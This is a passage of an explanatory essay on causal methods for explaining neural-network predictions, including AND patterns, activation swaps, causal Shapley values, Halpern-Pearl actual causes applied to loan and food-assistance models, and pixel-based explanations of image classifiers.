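Both networks output 1 when a and b are present and 0 otherwise, so each has exactly one pattern, ab, with an effect of 1. The first network has a unit that is on only when both variables are present. The second lacks this unit, but masking input variables cannot reveal the difference.

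The third reason is transfer. Zhang and colleagues argue that patterns may be more fundamental than neurons because the same patterns recur across inputs and models, whereas individual neurons do not transfer as well. Recurrence across inputs suggests that a pattern reflects something general the network learned, but recurrence across models is weaker evidence about their inner workings. Two networks with the same outputs on every masked state, like the two small networks, must have the same AND effects whatever happens inside them. Models trained successfully for the same task usually have similar outputs, so we should expect them to share some patterns.

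The overlap is also limited. Ren and colleagues compared normally trained five-layer networks that differed only in their initial weights, and the similarity scores were below 0.4.

### Intervening on hidden activations

To find out whether a network has a component that acts like C_S, we have to change the numbers inside it. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a way to do this called causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple causal model matches both the network's outputs and its internal causes and effects.

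The post's example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and stores the sum somewhere, then adds the third. For the input (1, 3, 5), the stored sum should be 4 and the output 9. For (4, 5, 6), the stored sum should be 9. If we run the network on the first input but copy in the stored value from the second run, the output should become 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 is evidence that we found where the network stores the sum. The hypothesis passes if such swaps give the predicted result for all inputs.

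The same test distinguishes the two small networks. We run each network with both variables present, but replace one hidden unit's value with its value from a run where variable a is masked. If the unit acts like C_ab, the output should fall from 1 to 0. It does in the first network. In the second, replacing the three units' values one at a time gives outputs of −0.5, 1.5 and 1, so none of the units passes the test.

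A swap could also produce the missing output of 3 in the worked example. Suppose a place inside the network carries only C_abc. We run the complete input but replace the value at that place with its value from a run where a is masked. The patterns a and bc stay on, so the output should be 1 + 2 = 3. If the place instead carries all the information about a, the output should be 2, and if it has no influence, the output should stay at 6. This experiment would let us interpret w_abc as the effect of one intervention.

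A pattern is hard to locate because it could be spread over many neurons, and the number of possible places in a large network is, according to the post, astronomical. Choosing a larger group of neurons doesn't solve this by itself, because copying an entire layer may just reproduce the masked run. A failed search therefore does not prove that the pattern has no place in the network. Zhang and colleagues may be right that each pattern belongs to the network as a whole, but on that view they have no intervention on the pattern itself.

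### Building a network with a unit for each pattern

Another approach is to build the patterns into the network. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) designed networks in which every hidden unit represents an AND pattern. Each unit depends only on a particular set of input variables, and masking any of them sets the unit to zero. The output is a weighted sum of the units, so w_S for a pattern is the sum of value times weight over the units that represent it.

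The units form layers, and a unit in a later layer is on only if all the earlier units it uses are on, so switching off a unit also switches off any later unit that uses it. We could build the worked example with units for a and bc in the first layer and a unit for abc in the second, which uses both of them. Setting the bc unit to zero also switches off abc, so the output falls by 5. Cutting only the direct connection from bc to the output lowers the output by 2, which is w_bc. Here the pattern effect is the effect of a single intervention on a connection rather than a unit, with all the inputs unchanged.

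The network that Chen and colleagues designed calculates exact Shapley values in one run, apart from tiny rounding errors. It classified 99.16% of MNIST digits and 89.34% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. An earlier design also gave exact values but could combine at most four variables, and its accuracy was 40.18% on MNIST and 20.48% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks had already passed 95% on CIFAR-10, so the newer design probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

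HarsanyiNet is a working image classifier with patterns as real components, but Chen and colleagues designed it that way, so it does not show that ordinary networks have them. To test whether an ordinary network does, someone would have to find where its strongest patterns might be, perform the swaps and compare the changes in the output with the predicted effects.

### What "mathematical causality" gives up

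Ren and colleagues write that they study the "mathematical causality between the input and the output of the DNN" (deep neural network). Masking can support this claim if it is taken literally, because it then covers only how the output changes when someone changes the input, not the nodes in between. In the same paper, they go further by calling each w_S the causal effect of a pattern and saying that the graph encodes the network's inference logic.

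The phrase also implies nothing about the world that produced the data. For example, masking the loan applicant's expenses leaves the cashflow value unchanged, so it does not give the score the applicant would get by spending less.

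## Explaining a prediction when the inputs cause one another

Suppose a bank's neural network rates a loan applicant as high risk, and the applicant asks what would have had to be different for a lower risk rating. The applicant can only change their circumstances, and one such change may alter several of the network's inputs at once. For example, spending less may also improve their cashflow. Changing single inputs while leaving the rest fixed therefore doesn't answer the applicant's question.

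Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object on these grounds to counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar input that would have received a better decision. Such an explanation doesn't tell people how to reach the suggested input. It may combine low expenses with an unchanged cashflow, which nobody can achieve, or list two changes when the first would cause the second. Karimi and colleagues propose looking for the smallest set of interventions in the person's situation that would lead to the better decision. This requires both the network and a causal model of its inputs.

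### Direct and indirect effects

Reddy and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts income from socioeconomic background, education and job role. In the real world, background influences education and job role, and education influences job role. If we change only the background input, we measure its direct effect on the prediction but miss its indirect effect through education and job role. Reddy and colleagues argue that, for fairness, background should have no direct effect on the predicted income but may have an indirect one.

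Let x* be a baseline value of an input X and x the value we want to assess. Let Z(x) be the values that the inputs directly influenced by X take when X is set to x. Then:

- total effect = E[f(x, Z(x))] − E[f(x*, Z(x*))]
- direct effect = E[f(x, Z(x*))] − E[f(x*, Z(x*))]
- indirect effect = E[f(x*, Z(x))] − E[f(x*, Z(x*))]

Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is true only if the network adds the contributions of X and Z. Suppose high expenses always cause negative cashflow, and the network outputs 0 with neither, 1 with high expenses alone, 2 with negative cashflow alone and 6 with both. The total effect of high expenses is 6, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 2. The direct and indirect effects add up to 3 less than the total. This difference is the joint effect of the two inputs, calculated as 6 − 1 − 2 + 0,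 in the same way as for a causal pattern of order 2.

Reddy and colleagues add connections between the inputs according to a causal graph. Training alternates between two phases. The first freezes the new connections and trains the rest of the network. The second trains the whole network using input values computed from their causes, with a penalty when the computed and recorded values differ. The method can use a partial graph but assumes no hidden common causes. It also requires training a new network, so it can't explain the one the bank already uses.

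The evidence is weaker for indirect effects than for total effects. In the synthetic data, one input affects the outcome only through other inputs, so its indirect and total effects are equal. Yet the reported error is 0.04 for its total effect and 3.09 for its indirect effect. Either the two results use different scales, or large errors in the direct and indirect effects cancel when added. For data on cars' fuel economy, the researchers drew the graph themselves and checked each arrow by asking GPT-3.5. The "true" effects in that comparison presumably depend on the same graph, which favors the method that was given the graph.

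### Shapley values with a causal graph

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the graph outside the model, so their method works on any existing predictor. They calculate Shapley values in the usual way, but define the value of a set S of known features as

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

Unlike in Janzing and colleagues' version, the intervention here changes the real features, so any features they influence respond.

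One example is a model that predicts bike rentals, with season and temperature as inputs. Suppose its prediction depends only on temperature and rises by 100 rentals for each degree above the yearly average. An October day and a December day are both 2 degrees below that average, so the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than normal for each. But the usual temperature is 2 degrees above the yearly average in October and 8 degrees below it in December.

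If we set the December season first, the expected prediction falls by 800, and setting the actual temperature then raises it by 600. If we set the temperature first, the prediction falls by 200 and the season adds nothing. The causal Shapley values are the averages over the two orders:

| | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring causes among the inputs | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
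| Causal Shapley values | +100 | −300 | −400 | +200 |
| Setting causes before their effects | +200 | −400 | −800 | +600 |

Every explanation adds up to −200 for each day, but only the last two show that the December day was warm for the time of year. Heskes and colleagues found a similar contrast in a model trained on real rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. The ordinary Shapley values for the two days were almost identical, but the causal ones were not.

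To use the method, the analyst only has to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and decide for each group whether its members are correlated because of a common cause or because they influence each other. The rest comes from the training data. The method needs no equations because v(S) is an average over many cases rather than a claim about what would have happened in any one of them.

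A causal Shapley value still does not measure the effect of changing a feature, as Reddy and colleagues point out. In the example, setting the season to December lowers the expected prediction by 800, but the season's value is −400 because half of the orders fix the temperature first, and setting the season then adds nothing. Always setting causes before their effects avoids this problem here, but it makes the values sensitive to the declared causal order. Suppose a network computes the exclusive or of two independent inputs and outputs 1. Each input has a Shapley value of ¼. If we declare that the first precedes the second, the values become 0 and ½, even if neither input influences the other.

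### Halpern and Pearl's actual causes

The loan applicant wants to know whether lower expenses would have moved the score across the threshold and changed the decision. The share of the score that expenses account for does not answer this. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause fits the question better, because it concerns whether a particular outcome would still have occurred.

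Under the simplest test, the "but-for" test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known counterexample. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw fails the test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, whichever facts we hold fixed.

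A set of variables with their actual values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The variables had those values, and the outcome occurred.
2. Changing the variables to some other values would have prevented the outcome, possibly while we hold some of the remaining variables at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Earlier versions also allowed us to hold variables at values they never had, which gave odd results. For instance, a lamp might have three switches with three positions each, and light when at least two switches are in the same position. If two switches match and the third differs, the earlier versions count the third as a cause of the light, but the 2015 version does not.

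We can apply the definition to the earlier a-b-c example, where the output was 6 with all three variables present. We take the outcome to be "output at least 2" and change a variable by masking it. Masking b or c lowers the output to 1, so each is a cause. Masking a leaves the output at 2, so a is not a cause, even though all three variables have a Shapley value of 2. The variable a also cannot be part of a larger cause, because any such set would include b or c and so fail the third condition. Holding variables fixed makes no difference in this example because the inputs do not influence one another.

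The causes depend on where we put the threshold:

| Outcome | Actual causes | Smallest sets sufficient by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Output at least 1 | a with b; a with c | a; b with c |
| Output at least 2 | b; c | b with c |
| Output at least 3 | a; b; c | a with b and c |

The last column instead lists the sufficient sets of variables, those that produce the outcome when we mask all the others. In this example, every cause contains at least one variable from each sufficient set, because preventing the outcome means disabling every set that could produce it.

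### Searching for all the causes

Strobel and colleagues compute the actual causes of a network's prediction when the inputs follow a Boolean SCM, in which every variable is either 0 or 1. Their loan example has five inputs:

| Variable | Equation | Applicant's value |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, high income | U₁ | yes |
| X₃, high expenses | X₁ ⊕ U₃ | yes |
| X₅, has a guarantor | U₅ | no |
| X₂, negative cashflow | (X₃ and not X₁) ⊕ U₂ | yes |
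| X₄, unsecured exposure | (X₂ and not X₅) ⊕ U₄ | no |

The network's risk score for this applicant is 0.66, and the bank counts 0.5 or more as high risk. To find out what a change would do, we first work out the background factors U from the applicant's actual values, then make the change and recompute the variables that depend on it.

Setting expenses to low reduces the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Cashflow stays negative, because in this model expenses affect cashflow only for people without a high income. Setting only cashflow to positive does not change the rating, because it also switches unsecured exposure from "no" to "yes". If we hold exposure at "no", the rating becomes low risk, so negative cashflow is the second cause.

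Only the first cause is useful as advice. According to the model, an applicant who improved their cashflow and let the consequences follow would still be high risk. Someone who wants to know what to do should look for causes that they can act on and that change the prediction without holding any other variable fixed.

An exhaustive search would try every way of giving each variable one of three roles: changed, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation. With 28 variables, there are 3²⁸ (about 23 trillion) combinations. Strobel and colleagues combine bound propagation with branch and bound to avoid testing most of them individually.

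For each candidate cause, the algorithm starts with the roles of all the other variables undecided. It gives each undecided variable an interval that covers its actual value and the values its equation could give. It passes these intervals through the causal model and then through the layers of the network. In the causal model, it uses formulas such as ab for "a and b" and a + b − 2ab for a ⊕ b. This bound propagation produces an interval guaranteed to contain every score the undecided roles could give.

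If the whole interval lies at or above 0.5, no choice of roles can change the rating, so the algorithm rejects all the choices at once. If it lies entirely below 0.5, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise the algorithm branches on an undecided variable, trying both roles for it and computing new bounds. For high income, the first interval is 0.08 to 1.00, so the algorithm branches. After it has branched on cashflow and then on expenses, all four resulting intervals lie at or above 0.5, so high income is not a cause.

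The algorithm tests small candidate sets first and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found. Strobel and colleagues prove that it finds every minimal cause and no others, along with the smallest set of variables to hold fixed for each. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so the program rechecks each result at high precision. In the worst case the algorithm is no faster than exhaustive search, so any time saved depends on rejecting large groups early.

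They tested it on randomly generated causal models, with nine runs for each size and a limit of 180 seconds per run:

| Variables | Median time | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| 20 | 5.8 seconds | 92.0 seconds |
| 28 | 34.5 seconds | no run finished |
| 30 | 122.3 seconds; a third of runs did not finish | no run finished |

All runs with up to 28 variables finished. With ten variables, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units barely changed the running time. But a complete list of causes can be hard to use. About 30% of the cases that finished had at least 15 causes, and only 18.5% of all the causes involved five variables or fewer, so explanations as short as "high expenses" were rare.

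### The food-assistance study

Strobel and colleagues also studied the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance program in the United States. They trained a network to flag households whose benefits might have been decided wrongly and asked why it flagged them. Ten of the 20 yes-or-no inputs are facts such as whether a household has an elderly member. The program's regulations define the other ten, such as whether the household passes the asset test, in terms of these facts.

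The study used all 11 distinct profiles of flagged households in the test data. The median number of causes per profile was 23 with the causal model and 50 when the researchers removed the arrows and treated all 20 inputs as independent. Of the 1,118 causes found without the arrows, 14.8% exactly matched a cause found with the model, and 14.9% were "spurious". The remaining 70% would also have removed the flag, but each contained a smaller cause.

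"Spurious" is a misleading label here. The researchers changed the variables in each reported cause, recomputed the ten derived inputs, and counted the cause as spurious if the household stayed flagged. But Halpern's second condition lets us hold other variables at their actual values. If we hold all of them, we get the input that the independent analysis tested. Every cause found without the arrows therefore still meets the second condition when the arrows are included, so it either is an actual cause or contains one. Negative cashflow in the loan example would fail the researchers' test, yet Strobel and colleagues count it as a cause. The 14.9% is better read as the share of explanations that would fail as advice under the assumed model, because the change's effects on other inputs would undo its benefit.

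The network's accuracy was 62.8%, barely better than the 60.3% from always choosing the more common answer. The causes are still valid because they explain the network's flags, not the errors in the benefits. The causal model is a bigger concern because it leaves out deductions, state waivers and special households, and Strobel and colleagues warn that a more complete model could give a different percentage. Even so, this is a favorable case for the method because regulations specify how the inputs depend on each other, whereas no such rules exist for how a borrower's income affects their spending.

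### Getting the causal model right

The guarantees cover only the search, so if an arrow or an equation in the causal model is wrong, the algorithm will find exactly the causes that follow from the wrong model. Learning the graph from data is risky because data alone often fit several graphs, as they did in the example of Cheryl's bananas.

Even a correct graph is not enough to explain a prediction. A second applicant in the paper has low income, high expenses, positive cashflow, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, and the network again outputs high risk. If we treat the inputs as independent, changing any one of them doesn't alter the rating, and the causes are three pairs: income with expenses, income with exposure, and expenses with exposure. With the causal model, low income is a cause by itself, because raising income also changes expenses.

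But the expenses change in a strange direction. The equation X₃ = X₁ ⊕ U₃ normally gives high expenses to people with high incomes. This applicant has high expenses despite a low income, so U₃ must be 1, and raising their income makes their expenses low. In this model, whatever made their expenses unusually high at a low income also makes their expenses unusually low at a high income.

Suppose that 10% of people with low incomes and 90% of people with high incomes have high expenses. A different equation would fit these figures equally well, using one background factor for a person's expenses at a low income and a separate, independent one for their expenses at a high income. An experiment that raised people's incomes could not distinguish the two equations either, since under both, 90% would have high expenses afterward. But under the second equation, this applicant's expenses would have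 a 90% chance of staying high if their income rose. If they did stay high, the network would still output high risk, so low income would not be a cause.

The advice we give one person can therefore depend on details that data on groups cannot determine. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee such advice will work without the full causal model. It also describes a method that needs only the causal graph and is meant to give advice that works with high probability, which seems a more realistic goal for a bank.

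Restricting variables to two values causes further problems. "High income" needs a cutoff, and a raise that leaves income just below it counts as no change. With continuous variables, infinitely many changes would be possible, and someone would have to decide which to allow and how to compare their sizes. Strobel and colleagues leave this for later work.

### Causal explanations of image classifiers

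Explanations of image classifiers usually leave out the graph. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) treats each pixel as an input variable that can be kept or masked. The outcome is that the classifier still gives its original top class. An explanation is a smallest set of pixels that still produces that class when all the others are masked, like the sets in the last column of the earlier threshold table.

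Finding such a set exactly is intractable, so the tool ReX approximates it. ReX divides the image into four random rectangles, tests their combinations, and divides the useful rectangles further. After repeating this from different starting divisions, it ranks the pixels and reveals them in order until the network predicts the original class again. The explanations covered 3% to 5% of the image on average. They are sufficient by construction but may contain a few unnecessary pixels.

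An input may have more than one sufficient set. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) extends the method to find several. In a photograph that a network correctly labeled "tennis racket", two parts of the racket were each sufficient for the label. Part of the player's shorts was also sufficient, with slightly higher confidence (0.25 against about 0.23). A single explanation could easily have missed the network's faulty reliance on the shorts. Of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, about 92% had at least two sufficient parts that did not overlap. The share was 48% when each part had to keep 90% of the original confidence.

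Both papers assume, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did, that pixels do not cause one another. The 2023 paper adds that this assumption is false for tables. Overwriting one entry in a table is still as valid a test of the network as covering part of a photograph. I think the more important difference between tables and photographs is what people ask about them. Loan applicants ask what would have happened if they had spent less, but people rarely ask what label a photograph of a cat would have had if the cat had grown up with different ears.

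### Which method to use

The right method depends on the question and on how much the analyst knows about the inputs:

| Question | Method | What it needs besides the network |
|---|---|---|
| How does the output change on average when we set one input? | Average causal effect | Training data |
| Which parts of this input act together? | Causal patterns | A choice of input variables and baseline values |
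| Which part of this image is enough for its label? | Minimal sufficient sets | A masking value |
| How much does each feature contribute, including through the features it influences? | Causal Shapley values | A partial causal order, the reason for any correlations within each group, and training data |
| How much of a feature's effect passes through other features? | Direct and indirect effects | A causal graph, no hidden common causes and, for Reddy and colleagues' method, a new network |
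| Which smallest sets of facts was this decision due to? | Actual causes | A threshold and a full causal model, with binary variables for Strobel and colleagues' method |
| What could this person do to get a different decision? | Smallest interventions, with nothing held fixed | A full causal model, or a graph if a high probability of success is enough, and a list of what the person can change |
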